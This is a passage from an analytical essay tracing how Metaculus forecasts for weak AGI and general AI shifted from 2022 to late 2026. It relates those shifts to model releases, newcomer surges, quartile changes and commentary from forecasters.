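| 19 June | Gato | 9 January 2029 | – |
| 22 June | | 5 March 2029 | – |
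| 3 July | Minerva | 21 March 2029 | 28 June 2036 (July, day unknown) |
| September | | – | 30 July 2043 |
| 31 October | | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December | ChatGPT | 30 October 2027 | – |

On 29 March DeepMind described Chinchilla, a language model a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher because DeepMind had trained it on far more text, so other developers could expect better models from the same amount of computing. It also raised the best score on MMLU, the subject test in the general AI question, from 60% to about 68%. Google's PaLM followed on 4 April. It could explain jokes and solve many school word problems, and it scored about 85% on Winogrande, where the weak AGI question requires 90%. Two days later OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which made far more convincing pictures than DALL-E, although neither question requires image generation.

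Gato, which DeepMind announced on 12 May, was more relevant to the conditions. According to the abstract of its paper, *A Generalist Agent*, a single network could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Google's Minerva, which followed at the end of June, was a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical texts. It solved about half of a set of competition problems, compared with about 7% for earlier models. This was relevant to the SAT condition, although Minerva could not read diagrams. ChatGPT, released on 30 November, was good at conversation, but OpenAI had trained it to say that it was an AI, which would give it away in a Turing test.

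### The fall in April

On 12 April, Leong reported that the forecast had dropped six years, from 2042 to 2036, and thought recent papers had probably caused it. This was probably the weak AGI question, because the forecast started at 2042 and his phrase "publicly known" comes from that question's original title. One of his readers, Ryan Carey, also described the criteria as four tasks that were "already almost solved", which doesn't fit the other AGI question because it requires assembling a model car.

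Later readings show that Leong's post, which gave a date of 2036 on 12 April, was about the weak AGI question. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Scott Alexander reported that the forecast for "weakly general AI" had drifted around the 2040s for about a year and then dropped to 2033 within a week. Two days later, a reader replying to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gave the forecasts for both questions as 2032 for weak AGI and 2045 for general AI. Leong's date fits the first and is far too early for the second.

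Alexander called the drop the sharpest correction in the question's history, but he noted that the forecast had already been at 2033 in 2020. He doubted that the news justified the drop. PaLM and DALL-E 2 seemed to him no more important than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he counted four or five equally exciting results in the preceding ten years. Yet forecasters had cut the expected wait from 20 years to 10. If results like these arrive every two years or so, a forecaster should have allowed for most of them in advance.

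The reply to Gaensbauer also gives the lower and upper quartiles, which were 2026 and 2044 for weak AGI and 2032 and 2067 for general AI. If forecasters spread their probability evenly between the median and the upper quartile, the chance of weak AGI by October 2042 had risen from 50% to about 72%, and the chance of general AI by mid-2057 had risen from 50% to about 64%. The general AI date moved by slightly more years, but the probability forecasters gave it changed less.

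The general AI date moved surprisingly far. None of the three systems released around the start of April controlled a robot, and the robot condition was the furthest from being met. Forecasters may have been responding to a sense that AI was speeding up, without rechecking the question's conditions.

For a few days the weak AGI median changed from hour to hour. At about 2 p.m. on 19 April, the New Savanna blogger saw a median of November 2032, and at 4:42 p.m. it was 14 June 2032. The question had a little over 350 forecasters, so the newest forecast had just under 3% of the weight. One person who put all their probability before the median would have made the median about four months earlier, and two could have caused that afternoon's fall.

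### Gato and the fall to 2029

The weak AGI median fell by three years and three weeks around the announcement of Gato, from 30 January 2032 on 21 April to 9 January 2029 on 19 June. These surviving readings date from three weeks before the announcement and more than five weeks after it, so they do not isolate Gato's effect. At least part of the fall came quickly, because people were already arguing about it around 20 May.

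This fall of three years moved more probability per year than April's fall of almost eleven, because forecasters had put much more probability on each of these earlier years. Based on the April quartiles, they gave weak AGI about a 36% chance of arriving before 9 January 2029. By 19 June they gave it 50%, a rise of 14 percentage points, compared with 22 in April. The June fall also took the median date well below its 2020 low for the first time.

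In the comments on Jotto999's LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the forecaster David Johnston explained why he had moved his date from 2034 to 2026. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and video games in a single system, and thought the abilities might exist separately for years, until Gato combined them. The community's date was 2042 when his was 2034.

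His reasoning closely fits the question's single-system requirement. Gato removed one reason to expect a delay, although it was far from qualifying. Its chat was poor, and it had learned the Atari games by imitating recordings of specialist programs, which had needed far more than 100 hours of play. Johnston added that he tends to defer somewhat to the community, so even his forecast was not entirely a response to Gato.

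### Minerva, the late summer and ChatGPT

The weak AGI median barely moved when Google announced Minerva. It was 5 March 2029 a week before the announcement and 21 March 2029 a few days after. This suggests that impressive releases did not reliably move the date. Forecasters may have needed longer to notice Minerva, but PaLM had shifted the date within about a week.

The general AI date moved seven years later, from 28 June 2036 in July to 30 July 2043 in September. No AI release or public failure in those weeks explains the change, and the weak AGI date had no similar setback, at least through the end of October. A few enthusiastic forecasts may have briefly pulled the general AI date earlier in July.

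ChatGPT had little effect on the forecast at first. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), a New Savanna blog post from 9 December, gives the median forecast for weak AGI in its title. The blogger asked whether ChatGPT had moved the forecast and concluded, "If so, not by much." The median had been somewhere in 2028 on 31 October, so by the time of the post it had moved two to fourteen months earlier, and some of that may have happened before ChatGPT's release.

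The effect was small partly because nine days is a short time, but more because people who followed AI closely enough to forecast it had already been using similar models for months when ChatGPT reached the public. ChatGPT was easier to talk to than those models, but it accepted only text and brought the video game condition no closer to being met.

### The turn in December 2021

The forecast date for weak AGI moved from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 around the start of April 2022, before PaLM and DALL-E 2 were released. About a quarter of the whole fall therefore came before the releases that people usually credit for it.

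The general AI date may also have started to fall early, in about December 2021, judging by the plot in the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Gwern Branwen, a writer and researcher, found this puzzling. He commented that a fall starting in February 2022 or later would have had obvious causes, such as Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato, but he could think of nothing pivotal in December.

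Another commenter suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers were just beginning to notice how much it helped with arithmetic and logic. Another possible explanation is Gopher, which DeepMind described on 8 December 2021. Gopher set the 60% record on MMLU that Chinchilla later broke, so it was directly relevant to one of the general AI question's conditions.

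The commenter who proposed chain-of-thought prompting as an explanation also thought the data were too noisy to date the turn, since some forecasts from early 2022 were later than those from late 2021. He preferred to read the plot as one steep drop in early 2022, then a noisy period of flat or slowly falling dates. The general AI forecasts support his reading, since the date was 2045 in April and still 2040 in October, with large swings in between. The weak AGI date, by contrast, moved earlier in every season of the year.

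The weak AGI date had been falling gradually since the winter, so the releases of PaLM and DALL-E 2 cannot have started the fall. They could still have caused most of it, because the date fell fastest in the days after the releases, and the gradual decline alone would not have produced a ten-year drop in three weeks.

### New forecasters or changed minds

In the comments on Leong's post, AllAmericanBreakfast noted that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, an increase of about 20%. Halperin gave the count as 354, up from 284 a month earlier, so most of the month's newcomers had arrived in those few days.

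AllAmericanBreakfast attributed the fall to a surge of attention. The new papers had caused excitement, and at the start of April Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, had published an extremely pessimistic post on LessWrong. Alexander thought the post might matter because many people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong. An earlier debate there, between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had moved a related Metaculus forecast by a few percentage points without any new AI system. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them seem to hold it. Yudkowsky's post and PaLM appeared within days of each other, so timing alone can't separate their effects.

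Halperin wanted to know whether existing forecasters had moved their dates earlier or new forecasters had joined with earlier dates. He thought both would be equally informative in a market with real money. Newcomers there have to risk money, and anyone who disagrees can profit by betting against them. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which favours newcomers, and has no such check.

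The newcomers alone could have produced the whole six-year drop. If none of the 294 existing users had changed their forecasts, the 60 newcomers would have had about 83% of the weight. If the existing users had given weak AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2036, the newcomers would have needed to give an average chance of only 52% to bring the median to 2036.

The median would also have moved just as far without any newcomers if 17 of the 294 existing users had returned and raised their probability from 40% to about 64%. The public figures for the median and the number of forecasters are compatible with either explanation, or with any mixture of the two.

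Some existing users may have revised their forecasts, though the evidence is weak. When the question had 298 forecasters, it had apparently received almost 18 forecasts in the past week, but only 14 people had joined since the count stood at 284, so at least a few of those forecasts probably came from existing users. Most of the newcomers had not yet arrived, so this is weak evidence about the following days.

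Metaculus could answer Halperin's question from its own records by recalculating the late April median using only the latest forecasts of people who had forecast by the end of March. If that median had fallen from 2042 to 2040 while the published one fell to 2032, newcomers would be responsible for most of the fall, whereas a drop to 2033 would mean they had little effect. Nobody seems to have published this calculation.

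Even the full records would leave some doubt, because existing users who come back may not represent those who stay away. Some also follow the crowd. The forecaster who wrote *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* admits to updating when a question gets a lot of attention, usually towards the crowd's view. If newcomers pull the median down and existing users follow it, the records will show existing users lowering their forecasts even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

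The newcomers had no earlier forecasts, so their dates don't show whether they had changed their minds. Some may have expected AGI in the 2050s until they read about PaLM, and others may have expected it in the early 2030s for years and only just discovered the question. Comparing them with people who joined in a quiet month, such as February 2022, would help. If those people also gave dates in the early 2030s, the April newcomers were probably typical of new users, and there were more of them.

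Even the number of forecasters is missing for the fall around Gato. Interest was certainly high, and within days a LessWrong reader shared *I made this clock, counting down the time left*, apparently a countdown to the weak AGI date. Johnston's account shows that at least one existing forecaster changed his mind for a good reason, but it can't establish why the others changed theirs.

In the separate Metaculus question *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), users predicted the date that the site's top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022. The question opened before the general AI question existed, so "AGI" almost certainly meant what the weak AGI question described. The answer was June 2030, only about fifteen months later than the community median that week. Top forecasters, and not just newcomers, therefore expected an early date, although the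 result does not show whether they had held that view before April.

### Whether the fall was predictable

A forecaster who knows that next month's evidence will lead them to say 2032 should say 2032 today. Yudkowsky accused the Metaculus forecasters of breaking this rule on the weak AGI question. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes him on watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed about Gato. He wrote that DeepMind had only combined components that researchers had already published, so Metaculus should have moved earlier.

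Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had no scored forecasts to compare with those he criticised, and had declined to name years. Without a date and a probability, nobody can check who was ahead. Another forecaster in the discussion made two predictions to show that foreseeing a fall means little. The forecaster gave an 80% probability that the general AI median would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and 85% that it would move five years later at some point in the same period. Both moves had happened by September.

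Yudkowsky had also wondered whether Metaculus users would do better at forecasting their own future forecast. The question about top forecasters was close to a test of this. When it closed on 26 April 2022, its 81 participants gave a median of May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The weak AGI median was then about January 2032, so they seem to have expected the top forecasters to be more cautious than the crowd, or the crowd's median to move partly back toward later dates. Two months later, the result was earlier than their lower quartile. Their forecast was too late, as Yudkowsky had complained of others, but some of the 81 had probably forecast in 2020 or 2021 and never updated.

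## 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

In early 2023, around the release of GPT-4, the forecast date for weak AGI moved roughly two years earlier. By autumn 2024 it had moved later again, to late 2027, but in the last weeks of that year it moved earlier, to October 2026. The forecast date for general AI moved from about 2040 to the early 2030s by mid-2023 and was still in the early 2030s in December 2024.

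### Before and after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, Leong reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that forecasters expected weak AGI in "a little over two years" and general AI in about ten. That puts the medians at around 2025 and 2033. He noted that the dates were for a public announcement, so a developer might have such a system earlier.

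In the last dated reading before GPT-4, on 9 December 2022, the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was 30 October 2027. Epoch AI recorded a median of 2039 for general AI on 11 October 2022, when the question had 314 forecasters. An undated comment in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* gives 2038 for general AI and puts weak AGI 11 years earlier, which would fit forecasts from the winter of 2022–23.

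GPT-4 was an obvious reason to move the weak AGI date because it came close to the required Winogrande score, exceeded the required SAT score, and was designed to accept images as well as text. But the December and March readings are more than three months apart, and ChatGPT was reaching a huge public in that time. People persuaded by trying it themselves could have moved the date at any point that winter, even though ChatGPT had taught experienced forecasters little. One reader of Leong's post wrote that before he could try the models, news about AGI had "the same breathless tone and hype" as cryptocurrency scams, and that only direct use could show that GPT-4 worked while IBM's Watson did not.

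In the EA Forum comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald listed the question's four conditions and replied that it was really about those, not about weak AGI. GPT-4 had not met the condition of exploring Montezuma's Revenge, so the question remained open however impressive its other abilities were.

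Some readers rejected the new dates. A commenter called titotal predicted no AGI in the next ten years, only a bubble that would deflate once people saw how badly the technology did where data were scarce or mistakes had serious consequences. Guy Raveh thought the forecasts were no better than a coin flip between one period and another. Gabriel Mukobi answered, correctly, that they must at least beat spreading the probability evenly over all future years, though this is a low standard.

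As in October 2026, the forecasts implied that superintelligence would come before general AI. Christopher King pointed out that Metaculus users expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI, but general AI about eight years after it. The commenter who saw an 11-year gap had noticed the same problem, with superintelligence forecast only about ten months after the first AGI.

### The Halloween extrapolation

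The straight line through all the general AI medians since 2020 fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and met the current date in October 2025. After Branwen pointed out that the trend had changed at the end of 2021, Gabe M, the LessWrong reader who had drawn the plot, repeated the fit using only the medians since the start of 2022. The new line fell by 16 years per calendar year and met the current date on 31 October 2023.

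In late March 2023 the second line stood at about 2033, ten years away. Each month the forecast date moved 16 months earlier while the calendar advanced by one, so the wait shrank by 17 months. At that rate, it would have reached zero in about seven months.

Gabe M presented this extrapolation as what would happen if forecasters kept updating in the same way, but there was little reason to expect that they would. Much of the fall since the start of 2022 had come in three weeks that April. Fitting a line through a sudden drop treats it as a steady decline, and nothing about the drop implied that another would follow. A reader called dsj made a similar objection, warning that the choice of model "can sometimes preordain the conclusion".

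A straight-line extrapolation also doesn't slow down as the wait gets shorter. The forecast wait for AGI fell from about 35 years in early April 2022 to about ten in late March 2023. If it kept falling by 25 years annually, it would reach zero within five months. If it were instead divided by 3.5 each year, it would be about three years in March 2024 and ten months in March 2025, and would never reach zero. Both extrapolations fit the same two forecasts, but they differ completely about when AGI would arrive.

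Even a perfectly fitted trend line would have predicted only the forecasters' opinion. If the median had reached the current date on Halloween, forecasters would have been giving a 50% chance that AGI had already arrived, even if no one had built a robot that could assemble the model Ferrari. The strongest argument for extrapolating the trend is that forecasters may respond to news too slowly, as Yudkowsky complained. A falling median would then tend to fall somewhat further, and it did, reaching October 2031 within months. That effect would end once forecasters caught up with the news.

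No system qualified on October 31, 2023. At the end of 2024, the median forecast for general AI was still about seven years away. The line through all the data was no more accurate, since it put the date at about 2040 in March 2023, seven years later than the median Leong had just reported.

### Dating the later readings

An article in The Decoder gives Metaculus forecasts of January 2026 for weak AGI, from 747 forecasters, and October 2031 for general AI. The forecasts date from no later than 18 July 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, reposted the article, and they may be up to four months older. The article mentions the Microsoft paper of late March and says the forecasts were 2042 and 2057 "about a year ago". Those dates had been out of date since mid-April 2022, so if "about a year" is exact, the article was probably first published in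 early April 2023.

When the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, its creator recorded a median of 18 October 2025. The opening date is missing, but the median is consistent with an opening in spring or summer 2023.

The next two readings, 12 November and 21 October 2027, come from the undated copies with 1,516 and 1,523 forecasters. A search listing stored on 21 December 2024 shows 1,554 forecasters, so both copies are older. The question had gained about 1.5 forecasters a day since July 2023, and at that rate the copies date from around the end of November 2024. In the first half of 2025 it gained only about 0.4 a day, judging by the 1,663 forecasters it had on 18 July. At the slower rate, the copies would date from mid-September and early October 2024. Autumn 2024 is therefore the best estimate for both, although a burst of new forecasters could put them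 outside this range.

### The time remaining

The median date alone can't show whether forecasters have become more or less optimistic, because time passes between readings. It helps to track the time remaining, which is the median date minus the date of the reading. If the median stays at January 2026 for a year, the time remaining shrinks by a year and the forecast is on schedule, whereas if the median moves a year later over that period, the time remaining is unchanged.

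| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | Time remaining | General AI median | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2022 | – | – | 2039 | about 17 years |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 4.9 years | – | – |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | a little over 2 years | about 2033 | about 10 years |
| Late March to 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 to 2.8 years | October 2031 | 8.2 to 8.6 years |
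| Autumn 2024 | 12 November 2027 | about 3 years | – | – |
| Autumn 2024, slightly later | 21 October 2027 | about 3 years | 31 July 2032 | almost 8 years |
| By 21 or 22 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 2.0 years | 1 January 2032 | 7.0 years |
| By 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 1.8 years | – | – |
| By 22 February 2025 | – | – | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 to 5.3 years |

Between the 2023 article and autumn 2024, the weak AGI median moved 21 or 22 months later. Nearly all of that delay matched the passing of time, and the time remaining grew by only a few months, so the loss of confidence was smaller than the change in date makes it look.

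A group of forecasters can produce this pattern without making a mistake. Suppose they believe that weak AGI has a 2% chance of arriving in any given month, however long they have already waited. Their median forecast is then always about 34 months away, so the predicted date moves one month later every month until the system arrives. A critic who says that AGI is "always three years off" would be describing the forecast correctly, but AGI could still arrive in any month.

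In May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by July 2024, and it didn't arrive. Removing that 25% and rescaling the rest would move the median to the date by which the original forecast had reached 62.5%. Estimating that date requires the forecast's upper quartile, but no record of it seems to survive from that spring. In the copy with 1,516 forecasters, the upper quartile is 2.4 times as far from the median as the lower quartile. If the 2023 forecast had the same proportions around its median of January 2026, the new median would be about November 2027.

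That is almost exactly the median in the autumn copies. The match is partly luck, because the calculation takes its shape from a later curve and spreads the probability evenly between the quartiles. But it shows that the date could have moved almost two years later just because forecasters saw that AGI had not yet arrived, even if they had not lost faith in AI.

Most of the forecasters were also new. The weak AGI question had about twice as many forecasters in autumn 2024 as in the 2023 article. The change was even greater on the general AI question, where at least 1,100 of the roughly 1,440 forecasters in December 2024 had joined since October 2022. So although the predicted wait held steady, forecasters who joined just after GPT-4 may have disagreed considerably with those who joined a year later, when other companies had caught up with GPT-4 but nobody had clearly surpassed it.

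### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Users could already ask earlier models for intermediate steps, as in chain-of-thought prompting, but those models had not learned to use the steps particularly well. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which strengthened the kinds of attempt that led to good answers. The model learned to split a problem into parts, notice its mistakes and try another approach. It also did better when it had more time to think, so developers could now improve answers by using more computing power on each one, as well as by training larger models. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

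OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December and announced its successor, o3, on 20 December. Using a very large amount of computing, o3 scored 87.5% on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* resolved to the day of the announcement. Its forecasters had given a median date of 8 July 2026 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 27 June 2025, about six months after it did. There were only four forecasters, so the question is weak evidence of how surprising the result was.

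The weak AGI date fell at about the same time. It was 21 October 2027 in the second autumn copy, 11 December 2026 in the listing stored on 21 December and 14 October 2026 in a copy stored on 30 December. More than ten months of this one-year fall had happened by 21 December, at most a day after o3 was announced. Some people in that listing may have forecast after the announcement, but o3 can hardly explain most of the fall unless a great many did. The full version of o1 and rumours about its successor are a more likely cause.

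The September preview seems to have mattered less. If the dating by forecaster counts is right, the weak AGI median was still in late 2027 some days or weeks after people could try the preview. One other indication of opinion from about that time comes from *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, in which Tamay asked Metaculus users the title's question. A copy that displays mid-September news stories about o1 shows a community prediction of 80% from 526 forecasters. They evidently thought sharp jumps likely, but they may have been thinking of 2022, and the 80% is not evidence that o1 had caused a jump.

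No forecaster seems to have explained the December fall as clearly as Johnston explained Gato's effect, so the evidence that reasoning models caused it is mainly the timing. The question's conditions support that explanation only modestly. Models had already passed the required SAT score, and solving olympiad problems does not help much with a game that keeps running while the player thinks. In the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against weak AGI because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system, and that objection still applied after o1 and o3. Forecasters may have reasoned more broadly that a new way of improving models had appeared just as people were wondering whether the old one was reaching its limits.

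The quartiles fit this explanation. Between the second autumn copy and the one from 30 December, the lower quartile moved less than four months earlier, from 25 December 2025 to 1 September 2025. The upper quartile moved almost three years earlier, from March 2032 to May 2029. If the probability is spread evenly between the quartiles and the median, the chance of weak AGI by May 2029 rose from about 59% to 75%. Much of the change therefore came from forecasters giving less probability to a long delay, as one would expect if they had feared that progress would stall.

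Newcomers probably didn't cause the fall alone. Only 31 people joined between the second autumn copy and the listing of 21 December. If nobody else had updated, the newcomers would have had about a third of the weight. To move the median to 11 December 2026, they would have had to give weak AGI an average chance of about 74% of arriving by that date, when the existing forecasters had given it 38%. A small group of enthusiasts could differ that much, but it seems more likely that some existing forecasters revised their dates too.

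### Four dates for general AI

The Metaculus forecasts quoted for the end of 2024 range from April 2030 to July 2032 for the arrival of general AI. Most of the disagreement disappears when the forecasts are listed in the order they were recorded.

The date July 2032 appears beside the weak AGI question in the copy with 1,523 forecasters, so it belongs to autumn 2024. For the general AI question, a copy with 1,421 forecasters gives 29 November 2031, and one with 1,437 forecasters, stored on 22 December 2024, gives 1 January 2032. One new forecast could move the date by about as much as the month between them. For December 2024, 80,000 Hours gives 2027 for the 25% point and 2031 for the median, which match the years in the copy with 1,421 forecasters. Because the median had just crossed into 2032 in the copy with 1,437, a one-year difference between written accounts may come from medians only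 a few weeks apart.

The April 2030 date, from the copy with 1,499 forecasters, is later. It may be from the last days of December or from any time in the next eight weeks. Someone who assigns it to December 2024 because it is roughly from that winter will conclude that the sources contradict each other, when the forecast had simply moved. (The August 2025 median, also July 2032, has nothing to do with the autumn 2024 reading.)

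The general AI date responded to reasoning models later than the weak AGI date. By 22 December, the weak AGI date had moved most of a year earlier, while the general AI date was about the same as in the 2023 article. The robot condition may explain the delay. When a trader on the Manifold market suggested connecting ChatGPT to a robot, someone who worked on language processing and lived with a roboticist replied that the model could not identify why a movement had failed, and so would gain little from reflecting on it. Small errors in controlling a robot can also ruin the result, whereas a written answer can be phrased in many acceptable ways. Better reasoning in text therefore might not make a model much better at fitting a small screw.

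The median date then moved 21 months earlier. The o3 announcement came just before or during this change and may have caused it, although o3 was not an advance in robotics. New forecasters could account for more of the change than on the weak AGI question. The 62 people who joined between the last two copies would have had 56% of the weight if nobody else had updated. They could then have moved the median to April 2030 by giving general AI an average chance of 58% of arriving by that date, compared with the earlier forecasters' figure of about 40%.

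Epoch AI recorded a 29% chance of general AI by 2030 in October 2022. Again assuming an even spread between the quartiles, the chance of arrival before 2030 was about 39% in the copy stored on 22 December 2024 and about 48% in the one from later that winter. Forecasters added about the same amount of probability to the years before 2030 over each interval, although the median moved seven years earlier over the first and less than two over the second.

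## 2025 and 2026: later dates, then a new fall

Between the end of 2024 and July 2026, the median date for weak AGI moved from October 2026 to August 2028. By late October 2026 it had moved about a year earlier, to 3 September 2027. The date for general AI moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to August 2033 that November. By July 2026 it was October 2032, and it then moved about two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. Both dates were still later than at the start of 2025, although AI models had improved greatly in the meantime.

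### The readings and their dates

A dash means that no quartile seems to survive. For the weak AGI question:

| Date of copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 | 21 |
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 | 20 |
| 30 October 2025 | – | 17 October 2027 | – | 24 |
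| About mid-November 2025 | – | 19 November 2027 | – | 24 |
| February 2026 | – | 20 February 2028 | – | 24 |
| 20 March 2026 | – | 11 April 2028 | – | 25 |
| 20 June 2026 | – | 23 June 2028 | – | 24 |
| 26 July 2026 | – | 23 August 2028 | – | 25 |
| 26 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 | 10 |

For the general AI question:

| Date of copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Years remaining |
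|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 22 February 2025 | 10 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 18 April 2038 | 5.1 |
| 9 August 2025 | 28 November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 6.9 |
| 30 October 2025 | 13 October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 7.6 |
| About mid-November 2025 | – | August 2033 | – | 7.7 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | – | 7.2 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – | 6.5 |
| 20 March 2026 | – | August 2032 | – | 6.4 |
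| 20 June 2026 | – | February 2033 | – | 6.7 |
| 26 July 2026 | – | October 2032 | – | 6.2 |
| 26 October 2026 | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 | 4.0 |

Most of these dates are reliable. The copy from 30 October 2025, for example, shows news stories from the day before. The mid-November date is an estimate, based on a Metaculus list that shows 568 comments on the weak AGI question. The question had 565 comments on 30 October and 592 in the March copy kept by Longterm Wiki, so at a steady pace it would have reached 568 about two weeks after 30 October.

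The October figures in the last row come from a Metaculus page that a search listing still dates to 26 July 2026. That date is three months too early, because it belongs to an earlier copy at the same address, which had the July figures. No copy from November or December 2026 seems to be available.

### Always two years away

In all six readings from the end of October 2025 to the end of July 2026, the median date for weak AGI was 24 or 25 months away, so it moved later by about one day each day. The median had also moved exactly 200 days later in the 200 days between 30 December 2024 and 18 July 2025.

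As in 2023 and 2024, forecasters could produce this pattern without becoming more pessimistic if they gave weak AGI the same chance of arriving each month. A median wait of two years implies a monthly chance of about 2.8%.

When the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, probably in 2023, its creator noted that the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. No system had qualified by that day, and twelve days later the median was 17 October 2027.

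As time passes without AGI arriving, the median forecast can move later by more than the time that has passed. In the August 2025 copy from Metaculus, forecasters gave weak AGI about a 36% chance of arriving by 26 July 2026, assuming the probability is spread evenly between each quartile and the median. If they had then removed all of that 36% and scaled up the rest, the new median would have been about July 2029, though the even spread probably makes that date a few months too late. The actual median in July 2026 was earlier, at August 2028, so forecasters had either become more optimistic over the year or still thought that an existing system might qualify.

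This explains much of why the date moved later while the models were improving quickly. Forecasters who had expected rapid progress in 2025 had no reason to move the date earlier when it came, but the lack of any announced qualifying system was a reason to move it later.

The weak AGI question's conditions made such an announcement less likely than progress in AI alone would suggest. No laboratory was visibly trying to meet them. A model that writes better software does little to help if the remaining obstacles are a 1984 video game, a long Turing test and a limit on old SAT exams. Each month in which stronger models came out and nobody ran the tests was some evidence that nobody would run them the next month either. I would expect such a forecast to stay roughly the same number of years away until a developer took an interest in the tests or forecasters began to expect lenient judges.

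### After GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed that it was not a bigger advance on its predecessors. The forecast readings don't show an immediate shift to later dates. According to Metaculus, the weak AGI median was 2 May 2027 three weeks before the release and 19 April 2027 three weeks after it. Because six weeks had also passed, the remaining wait had shortened by almost two months. Only 11 people joined the question between the two readings, so the release doesn't seem to have attracted many new forecasters.

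The forecast date moved 181 days later over the next two months. The August curve implied about a 3% chance that weak AGI would arrive in that time, and the fact that it didn't accounts for about two and a half months of the move. A small change of opinion is enough to explain the rest. In August, forecasters gave weak AGI about a 54% chance of arriving by 17 October 2027, and by the end of October they gave it 50%. Delayed disappointment with GPT-5 may have contributed to that four-point drop, but so may other events in September and October.

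The largest move to later dates on the general AI question came too early for GPT-5 to explain much of it. The median moved from 4 April 2030 in Metaculus's early 2025 copy to July 2032 in its copy from 9 August, two days after GPT-5's release. Between the two copies, the forecast chance of general AI by April 2030 fell from 50% to about 38%. The passing of time explains perhaps four of those twelve percentage points.

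New forecasters could explain the rest. The question gained 242 of them between the two copies, and they would have had about 95% of the weight if nobody else had updated. A rush of newcomers in April 2022 had probably helped to bring the dates earlier, but this group, if it was responsible, moved them later.

### Doubts about agents

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, may have brought people to the question that year. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research within about two years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had found no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. The scenario depends on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors.

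During 2025 some of its authors came to expect this to take longer. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The December update, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

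FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares the published forecasts of well-known researchers and forecasters. Of those compared, only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved to an earlier date across 2025. Metaculus users were among the many forecasters who moved to later dates, though neither Metaculus question is about automating office work.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) later concluded that even he had been too cautious. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026. He reports that it solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, and that he often forecast something halfway between the two.

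Metaculus users could have reasoned in the same way, but there is little direct evidence that they did, or that agents in particular worried them. In the October 2025 copy from Metaculus, reliable agents appear among the "key factors" for the weak AGI question with one vote, compared with 22 for an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, which was evidently a joke. Whoever added the agents also labelled them as a reason for a later date, although AI systems that could reliably complete more than 50 steps would seem to be a reason for an earlier one.

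### The general AI date turns first

In early 2026 the individual forecasters changed direction. According to FutureSearch, everyone in the comparison who revised a forecast between January and April moved to an earlier date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed their own revision mainly to faster-than-expected improvement in coding agents over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo was especially impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

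The general AI date began to move earlier at about the same time, going from August 2033 in November to August 2032 on 20 March. Most of this change came between the February copy and the one Longterm Wiki fetched on 15 March. Metaculus shortened the question's scale at some point that winter, which may explain part of the change.

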